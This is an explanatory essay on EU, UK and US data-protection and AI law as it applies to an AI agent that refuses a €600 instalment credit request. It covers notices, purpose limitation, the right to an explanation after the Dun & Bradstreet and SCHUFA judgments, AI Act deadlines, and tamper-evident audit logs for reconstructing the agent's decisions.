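|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Controller | Nothing, while it decides whom to give credit | Yes |
| Agent supplier | Processor | Fixing what the agent may access, or reusing the data for its own product | Only if it becomes a controller |
| Model company | Processor | Training its models on the data | Only if it becomes a controller |
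| Credit agency | Separate controller | Nothing, while it keeps files for its own purposes | Yes, about its own files |

The retailer's notice should still mention the processors, because they are recipients of the data. The GDPR lets a controller name only categories of recipients, such as "IT suppliers", but where an agent brings in additional recipients, the AEPD wants people to learn who they are.

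### Three notices for one application

On the form, the retailer can give the Article 13 notice and most of what Article 14 will require later:

> We will use your answers to decide whether you can pay in instalments and, if we agree, to manage your payments. An AI agent will make the decision. It will also use your orders from the past two years and a credit score from [credit agency]. To get the score, we will send the agency your name, address and date of birth. [Supplier] runs the agent for us, using a model from [model company]. If we refuse, we will delete this data, including the agent's copies, after six months. You can ask to see, correct or delete your data, and you can complain to [regulator].

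A linked page could add the remaining items: contact details, the legal basis, the other rights, any transfers abroad, the retention period for accepted applications and how the agent decides.

When the agent queries the credit agency, the applicant already has this information, so the law requires nothing more. A line on the screen would still be useful:

> We are now asking [credit agency] for your credit score. If you think its records about you are wrong, you can pause your request here.

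An applicant whom the agency has confused with someone else could then point out the mistake before the refusal. The ICO has raised the idea of notices and approval steps while an agent works. It accepts that they add "friction" but suggests that compliance may require them. The AEPD lists real-time information about data flows among the measures a controller can add to the legal minimum. Such messages reach only people who are present, so the sister in the order history would not see them. The message would become mandatory if the agent queried a second agency that the form didn't cover. The retailer should then send it before the query, since the query gives the applicant's details to a new recipient.

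The note is the hardest of the three. An employee wrote it for customer service, and using it to decide on credit is a new purpose. The retailer must therefore inform the applicant before the agent uses it:

> Your customer file contains a note that an employee wrote after talking with you about a late fee. We kept it for customer service. We would now like to use it to help decide your request. You can read the note first, ask us to correct it, or object to our using it.

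The retailer could mention staff notes on the form instead. That would meet the deadline, but an applicant could easily miss the mention among a dozen other items.

Neither version would by itself make the use lawful. The retailer must also show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or find another legal ground. According to Legal 500, the ICO's position is that an agent's ability to spot a new use for personal information doesn't make that use compatible. A customer who once argued about a fee probably wouldn't expect the argument to count in a credit decision years later. The retailer would probably do best to block the agent's access to the staff notes, and then it wouldn't need the third message.

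### How specific must a purpose be?

Suppliers sell agents partly on their ability to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out. Someone might ask an assistant to "sort out my move to Leeds", which could involve a landlord, a school, a doctor and an energy company. A supplier can't list all of that when the customer signs up, so it has a reason to state broad purposes for using data. Some of the organisations and experts the ICO consulted wanted agents to have wide access from the start, because context helps them learn and give more personal results. Others warned that too little access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. The UK government paper *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* also records that organisations have difficulty with the rules on the purposes for which they use data and on keeping data to a minimum.

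The ICO replies that the purpose must still be clear, and it sees a risk that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. An organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. In October the ICO added that neither the terms of service nor a user's instruction provides a legal basis for everything an agent then does. It also doubts that a company can call internal commercial product development "research" to reuse personal data.

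For an agent like the retailer's, the regulators have the better argument, because a specific purpose doesn't dictate the agent's steps. The purpose "to decide whether this customer can pay €600 in instalments" lets the agent choose which orders to look at first, but gives it no obvious reason to read about an argument. A purpose like "to provide and improve our services" doesn't rule anything out, so it isn't informative to the applicant.

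A general assistant's purpose is harder to specify, but each instruction could set its own purpose and limit the assistant to the data needed for it. Some people the ICO consulted suggested that users might give an agent access to more of their data as it proves reliable. This would be somewhat less convenient, but users would at least know what data the agent can access.

A user can approve an agent's access to their data, but this doesn't mean the other people in that data have approved it. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* (Malcolm, 2026), an ICO director gives the example of an agent that opens a user's contacts to invite friends to an event. The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals in their purely private affairs, so any duty to inform the friends would fall on the agent's supplier, if it counts as a controller.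 Under Article 14, the supplier could include the notice with the invitation, and would have to state where it got the friend's address and what it will do with it. The director expects the ICO to publish guidance in spring 2027.

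## When is a person owed an explanation of a decision?

A retailer could give every notice that data protection law requires without explaining to the applicant why the agent refused the €600. In the EU, the right to ask for the reason depends mainly on two articles of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions,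 and about their significance and likely consequences.

Neither article contains the word "explanation", but recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble, says that safeguards should include a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't create duties by themselves.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not, because its binding articles require only a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information about a system's logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, so Article 15 amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Górski still describes scholars as divided between a limited right to be informed and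 a full right to explanation.

The difference matters to a loan applicant. On the narrow reading, a lender could send everyone it turned down the same one-page description of its scoring method. On the broad reading, it would have to explain to each applicant why it turned them down.

### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took the broad reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

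The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency then disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied.

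CK challenged the City's decision in the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even €10 a month.

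The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of the result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The Court derived this mainly from the purpose of the right, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

But the Court did not endorse the expert's list. It held that a controller can't satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The controller also can't argue that its system is too complex to explain. It has to describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of their data it used. For scoring, the Court added, it might be enough to give a counterfactual, telling the person how far different data would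 have led to a different result. Testing a counterfactual properly needs care.

The Court also said that if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch between the two assessments, the agency would have to explain why the result it had sent CK differed from the one that lost her the contract. This part of the judgment could become important for AI agents, because the reason an agent gives can also differ from what produced its decision.

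### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet could not decide for itself to withhold an explanation to protect a trade secret. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that a national law can't settle that balance in advance.

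The retailer in the €600 case therefore couldn't refuse to explain just because its supplier keeps the agent's instructions confidential. It would have to show the authority what it wanted to withhold. If the supplier hadn't given the retailer the instructions, the retailer's supplier could be asked for them directly by the authority, whose powers cover processors as well as controllers. How much an authority or another auditor could learn from a language model company this way is a separate question.

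This procedure protects secrets better than it protects applicants, because few people would go to as much trouble as CK did. She first complained about a €10 contract before October 2019, and more than five years later the case went back to the national court in Vienna, which still had to decide what the agency had to tell her.

### When a score is already the decision

The credit agency had to explain the phone company's refusal because of an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which the CJEU (2023) decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency described its scoring method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

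Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal scholar writing about the SCHUFA case on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The open question was whether a score is itself a decision.

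The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the law counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would have no duty to explain it. The bank might have that duty, but it generally wouldn't have the information. The CJEU wanted to close this gap. It also described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

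The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and whether the term applies depends on how a particular lender behaves. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60% of them is harder to classify.

### The €600 refusal under the GDPR

The retailer's refusal meets the three conditions even without the SCHUFA judgment. The agent made a decision, and no employee saw it before the email went out. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant enough effect. €600 is a modest sum, but it's a good deal more than CK's phone contract. In her case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour, whose opinions advise the CJEU but don't bind it, stressed that a bad credit assessment can keep people from making contracts for their day-to-day needs.

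So the retailer must first show that it is allowed to let the agent decide. It could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but this is hard to defend if two employees could handle the requests in a morning. Relying on explicit consent looks safer, provided customers who decline can have a person decide instead.

The retailer owes the explanation itself only if the applicant asks for it. It then has a month to answer, or three in complicated cases. If the retailer's agent refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the credit agency that produced the score has also made a decision and must explain the score. If the agent often lets other information outweigh the score, the agency may owe only a copy of the data. An applicant can't tell from outside which is the case, so it makes sense to ask both the retailer and the agency.

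### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness for purposes other than detecting fraud. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

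Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

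Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, for Annex III systems, until 2 December 2027. Article 26(11) is in those sections, so the retailer doesn't have to give that notice yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the amended text, places the right to explanation in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The amendment did not postpone that chapter, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026.

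It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The retailer could therefore argue that its agent won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature left the article unchanged when it postponed so much else.

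Another part of the amending regulation favours the retailer. Under it, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would keep an agent first used in 2026 outside Article 86 even in 2028, unless its design changed significantly. But the same reading would also remove the agent's duty to identify itself as an AI, and a court may hesitate to go that far. Companies also often replace the model inside an agent, which a court might well treat as a significant change.

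For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or consumer credit law. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. It excludes some short, interest-free payment deferrals that a shop grants by itself, so whether it applies would depend on the shop's terms. The directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, and Górski considers the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation should contain, but notes that not everyone agrees.

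### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has loosened its rule on automated decisions. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), says the law has moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

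Article 22A covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. For most data, a controller no longer needs the person's consent or one of the other old exceptions to make one. Under Article 22C, it must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for special categories of data such as health, which would apply if the retailer's agent inferred diabetes from a customer's orders and used that in the decision. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the same distinction between special category and other data in the ICO's draft guidance. Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations.

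The guidance that should explain this is a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) dates it to 31 March 2026 and says the ICO will withdraw the previous version once the new one is final. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026), which lists access to credit among the significant effects. A British applicant refused the €600 could therefore expect information and a human review. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account but are not bound by it.

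Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. This adverse-action notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and may not leave out a principal one. If the staff note was a principal reason for the €600 refusal, an email that cites only the credit score would break this rule.

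In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau can withdraw its guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. Regulation B does exempt some small credit from the notices, so a retailer that charges nothing for credit and spreads the €600 over four payments or fewer would usually not have to send a notice.

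| Law | What triggers the duty | What the applicant gets | Does it cover the €600 refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied; usually also a human review | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | A high-risk system that makes or helps make decisions | Notice that the system is in use | Not before 2 December 2027 |
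| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | On request, an explanation and a human review | Yes, unless the credit is exempt |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and a chance to contest it | Yes, in the UK |
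| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | Yes, in the US, unless the credit is exempt |

### A person in the loop

Suppose the retailer has an employee review the agent's recommended refusals before they are emailed. She receives 200 an hour, which leaves her 18 seconds for each, and she approves them all. The retailer then argues that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that it owes nobody an explanation under the GDPR.

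In the UK, this argument would probably fail because the employee's involvement isn't meaningful. In the EU, the applicant could rely on the SCHUFA judgment and argue that the employee draws so strongly on the agent's recommendation that the recommendation itself counts as the decision. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies (DataGuidance, *Hamburg*, 2023).

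The CJEU wanted to stop organisations from circumventing Article 22 by treating the automated step as mere preparation, and an employee who approves everything would make that easy, even within a single retailer. The retailer could object that SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, but that difference removes only another of the Court's concerns, that a bank couldn't explain a score because it lacked the information.

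The case is harder when the employee is more careful. If she spends five minutes on each file and overrules the agent one time in ten, she is clearly involved, but the agent's recommendation still stands most of the time. Neither judgment settles whether that recommendation would count as a decision.

A law can avoid the problem by dropping the word "solely", as Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive do. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives another example, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, which lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whenever the results are applied to them. The same work reports that many scholars doubt the value of the GDPR's right because so many automated decisions fall outside it.

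Even without a right to an explanation, the applicant can demand a copy of their personal data. This includes the staff note. It also includes any credit profile the retailer or the agency has generated, because the CJEU treats a profile as personal data. An applicant who reads "argued about a late fee, be careful" in the note may well guess what happened.

### Small decisions and chains of agents

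Agents make many decisions that are too small for any of these laws. An agent may put a customer's complaint at the back of the queue, offer a delivery slot two days later than a neighbour's, or withhold a 5% discount. None of these is likely to affect anyone as much as a refusal of credit, but the effects can add up. A customer whom an agent always marks as difficult might wait longer and pay more for years. Since these laws cover decisions with a significant effect, the customer would have to find out about the marking and then argue that it was such a decision.

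A different problem arises when several agents share the work. One agent might summarise the applicant's file as "difficult payer", a second might combine the summary with the credit score into a risk grade, a third might apply the retailer's policy, and a fourth might write the email. If the third agent refuses everyone with a D grade, then by the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment the grade is the decision. If each agent has only a small influence on the outcome, there may be no single decisive step.

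The applicant could still point to a decision, because the refusal itself has the significant effect and the retailer is responsible for it. Explaining the refusal is harder. If another company runs the agent that wrote "difficult payer", the retailer may know no more about the phrase than a bank knows about a SCHUFA score, so it would need a contract that gives it access to that agent's records. The CJEU reads "decision" broadly enough to include several kinds of act, which should discourage companies from splitting a refusal into steps and denying responsibility for each one.

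Some chains of agents never produce a refusal. In recruitment, one agent might rank 300 candidates and another invite the top ten to interview, while the other 290 hear nothing. Not inviting someone can affect them as much as turning them down, so Article 22 probably applies, but candidates who never receive a decision have little reason to ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) would help, but only from December 2027. Annex III also covers recruitment, so the employer would then have to inform all 300 candidates.

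### Can a retailer explain what it doesn't know?

Both credit agencies could look up their scoring methods, even if they preferred not to disclose them. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", but the retailer may not know these because its agent runs on a language model.

One possible conclusion is that the retailer is not allowed to use an agent it can't explain to decide on credit. The GDPR prohibits these decisions unless the controller meets certain conditions, and the CJEU has held that the controller must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, which include transparency. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the controller from this duty, so a company that chooses a system it can't explain would be in breach as soon as an applicant asks for an explanation.

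CK's experience supports this argument. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that cost her the contract. A retailer that forwards its agent's written reasoning could likewise give customers an explanation that doesn't describe how the decision was made. The CJEU's Advocate General wanted people to be able to verify a "causal link" between the method and the result. That standard would be hard to meet with a model that can give different answers to the same prompt. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a similar position on Article 86, insisting in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

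The opposing argument is that an account of the data and criteria is enough. The Court didn't repeat the Advocate General's words about a causal link. It rejected the formula and a list of every step as explanations, and asked for an account that shows people which of their data the controller used. It also accepted that a counterfactual might be enough. A retailer can get both by rerunning the case with different inputs, without knowing what happens inside the model. Even the Advocate General thought that a controller need not disclose its algorithm if it describes the method, the criteria and their weighting.

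*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers some support for this view by comparing the GDPR's demands with those we make of people, who must be able to justify their actions to some extent. We don't expect a credit manager to explain her decisions in terms of her neurons, and she may be wrong about her own motives, like the shoppers who praised the weave of identical stockings. But the comparison is limited because the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions, except under certain conditions, and doesn't prohibit credit managers from making decisions. It's therefore reasonable to hold the retailer to those conditions more strictly.

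The view that data and criteria are enough fits the judgment better, but the retailer would still need more than its credit policy and the log, because neither shows what the agent relied on in this refusal. To explain that, the retailer needs at least some evidence of which information changed the outcome. It may be unable to get that evidence if it hasn't kept the prompt or can no longer run the same version of the model, and then it would be hard to answer the argument that it should not have let the agent decide. Neither CJEU case involved a language model, so for now national courts and authorities will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

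The retailer could also avoid most of the difficulty by giving the agent a smaller job. The agent could collect the applicant's income, credit score and late payments, and an ordinary program could apply a written rule to them, such as refusing anyone whose score is below 550. The retailer would know which rule had been applied, and an employee could check the agent's figures against the documents. The program would handle unusual applications badly, but the retailer could send those to the credit manager.

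## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Suppose the applicant asks for an explanation four months after the €600 refusal. By then the credit manager has rewritten the agent's instructions twice, the credit agency has updated its score, and an employee has edited the notes in the customer's file. The retailer can reconstruct the decision only from what its systems stored at the time of the refusal.

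### What a usable trace holds

| Item in the trace | What nobody could establish about the refusal without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions in force | Whether the credit manager had banned the use of staff notes |
| Exact versions of the model and the prompt | Whether the refusal came from the model the retailer had tested or from a later update |
| Sampling settings | How much chance the software allowed into the answer |
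| Retrieved documents, as they stood | Whether the note already read "be careful" when the agent opened it |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent asked the credit agency about the right person |
| Identities of the agent and the user | Whether the agent or an employee opened the file, and on whose instructions |
| Approvals | Who allowed the agent to refuse people without a human check |
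| Timestamps | Whether the agent refused before or after a change to the instructions that morning |

Sampling settings matter because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then draws one at random. The settings control how far the draw can depart from the most probable choice.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary bank whose customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage. The bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. The bank then has to find out which model version was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings it ran with, and who approved the release. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email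 threads.

A log can list every action and still omit details needed to reconstruct a decision. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields recorded for each action. Suppose the retailer's log lists all of the agent's tool calls, but for the credit query it records only the time and the tool. The retailer also needs the person searched for, the score and the score's date. The log covers 100% of the actions but only two of the five fields required for the credit query, or 40%.

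Missing fields can make a rule impossible to check. If the credit policy forbids refusals based on a score more than 30 days old, a program checking the log can reach one of three verdicts: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Without the score's date, every refusal gets the third verdict, however many other events the retailer logs. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they concede that it isn't a deep result. It is still a good reason to decide which fields to record by starting with the rules that somebody will have to check. This method works only for rules that a program can apply, which excludes those that depend too much on meaning, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer."

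Gaps in the log are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean that nobody gave one or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run, though they regard the problem as open. The retailer could at least have its software write "no approval requested" before each refusal.

### The audit trail around a run

Some items in the table come from outside the run. For example, an approval may be months older than the refusal, and the person who gave it may never have seen the applicant's name. An audit trail connects each trace to these outside events.

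Ojewale and colleagues propose a design with three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software report technical events, such as a new model going live or a change to the prompt. People use a form to record approvals, waivers of a normal safeguard, and attestations, for example that the company holds a licence for its data. Each entry includes the decision's owner, reasons, scope and any conditions.

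The store layer puts all these events in one sequence. Every entry has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model and the deployment. In the use layer, an auditor can check that the record is intact, pull out the timeline of one deployment or compare two versions of it. The system can also log who looked at which evidence.

For the retailer, an invented timeline might look like this:

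- 3 March: the credit manager approves the agent for requests of up to €1,000.
- 10 March: a risk officer waives the human check on refusals until 30 June.
- 2 April: a new version of the model goes live.
- 7 July: the agent refuses the €600.

The trace of 7 July would look normal. Only the audit trail shows that the waiver had expired a week earlier, so an employee should have seen the refusal before it went out. The trail also gives an auditor reason to ask whether anyone tested the new model. Ojewale and colleagues stress that a trail establishes the order of events and not their causes, so it can't show that the new model caused the refusal.

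They built a small open-source library to demonstrate the design and say that adding it takes modest effort, but they report no measurements. Nian and colleagues object that the design covers the stages of a model's life (training, release, monitoring) and lacks event types for what an agent does during a run, such as calling tools, retrying or delegating to another agent. That seems right, and the retailer would have to add those events itself.

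### Protecting the record

An auditor also needs to know that nobody altered the record after the applicant complained. In an ordinary database, anyone with the right password can change a row. Append-only storage accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, though the auditor has to trust whoever runs it. A hash chain lets the auditor check whether existing entries have been altered.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, software computes each fingerprint from the entry together with the fingerprint before it:

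fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start from a fixed value, the word "GENESIS". They use SHA-256, a standard function that produces 256-bit fingerprints. A toy rule can show the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The toy chain starts from 100.

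| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit agency returned a score of 560 | 3 × 100 + 560 = 860 | 860 |
| 2. Agent opened note 17 | 3 × 860 + 17 = 2,597 | 597 |
| 3. Agent refused €600 | 3 × 597 + 600 = 2,391 | 391 |

Suppose the retailer's policy is to refuse anyone below 550, and an employee who wants the refusal to look justified changes the score to 540. Entry 1 should now have the fingerprint 840, but the recorded fingerprint is still 860. If the employee corrects that too, entry 2's fingerprint no longer matches, because 3 × 840 + 17 ends in 537, not 597. Deleting the note in entry 2 would also be detectable, because the last fingerprint would then have to change to 180.

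A forger who changes the score can recompute the whole chain, which makes the log consistent again but changes the last fingerprint from 391 to 211. Only someone who noted 391 at the time, and kept it where the forger couldn't alter it, can detect this. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest storing fingerprints with an external timestamping service. They also write that replaying the chain reveals whether anyone has cut the log short, but this too depends on an outside copy. Without one, a forger could delete the refusal at the end undetected, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

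The toy rule would be useless in practice because a score of 1,560 gives the same fingerprint as 560. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Digital signatures also let an outsider confirm who wrote an entry without relying on the original system. Nian and colleagues rank integrity from level 0 (no protection) to level 3 (signed entries), with append-only storage and then hash chains in between.

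None of this proves that an entry was true when written, or that every event was logged. If the credit agency returned a stranger's score, the chain preserves that score. If the agent's software never logged that it opened the note, the chain is still intact but has no record of the note.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the work of examining that evidence, so even an excellent auditor will get no answer if the agent isn't auditable.

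They propose that anyone who publishes or supplies an agent answer six questions about it, on what they call an Auditability Card. The retailer's card might read:

| Question | The retailer's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with its arguments and result |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Completed steps, but not blocked or repeated ones |
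| Which rules can a program check from the record? | The maximum age of a credit score, but not whether a staff note was relevant |
| How far does the record trace responsibility? | To the agent and its instructions, but not to the employee who wrote the note |
| What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, with the latest fingerprint sent to an outside auditor every night |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No plan; the agent's supplier may have copies |

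The card is useful because it reveals weak answers before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues leave the pass thresholds to each organisation and give no evidence on where to set them.

Tests of a tool called Aegis are evidence that better records are practical. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the organisation's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a weak reason not to keep records. But Aegis mainly records which agent made a call, and only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

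Nian and colleagues' evidence that current agents fall short is more indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. They argue that a system that lets a model pass unchecked input to its tools is unlikely to keep trustworthy records either. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records themselves.

They also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that somebody with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, where the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can't show which tools an agent called or whether it followed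 a policy. All three tests used the researchers' own tools, and nobody has yet shown a full audit of one deployed agent following this plan.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after its release, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

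Those purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affects. Article 12 lists the fields a system must log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for credit systems. Biometric logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A retailer could therefore argue that its logs satisfy Article 12 even if they don't preserve the text of the staff note.

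Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 places this duty on providers, according to a summary by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. By contrast, they must keep a system's documentation for ten years. Article 26(6), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise.

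Article 26(6) covers only logs "under their control", so if the model company holds part of the record, such as the encrypted reasoning in OpenAI's Codex, the retailer isn't obliged to keep that part and needs a contract that gives it access. Six months is also short. An applicant who complains in the seventh month may find that the retailer has lawfully deleted everything, and CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract lasted more than five years. The article gives no other figure, though one could argue that six months isn't "appropriate" for credit decisions.

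The European Union postponed all three articles along with Article 26(11), so they don't bind the retailer before 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance.

### Standards for logs and traces

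Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks, and the main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft calls for logs of routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It covers error details, failed operations, retries and fallbacks, which ordinary traces often omit. But it imposes no fixed format, so two suppliers could follow it and produce incompatible logs.

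In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. Its catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the duties begin.

Developers already have a common, though unfinished, format for agent traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, describes a run as a set of "spans", each a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the field names and still has the status "Development". The monitoring company Honeycomb notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fills in many of these fields itself, including the conversation, the model and the tool.

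The format keeps changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every recent release, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. An auditor who searches a year of logs using only the new name could miss the older entries.

The default settings matter more in the €600 case. According to the vendor OpenObserve, the conventions don't capture prompts and answers by default because they may be sensitive, although investigating a bad answer usually requires that text. With those settings, the retailer's trace could show that the agent called a tool to open the customer's file, but not the prompt that contained the note.

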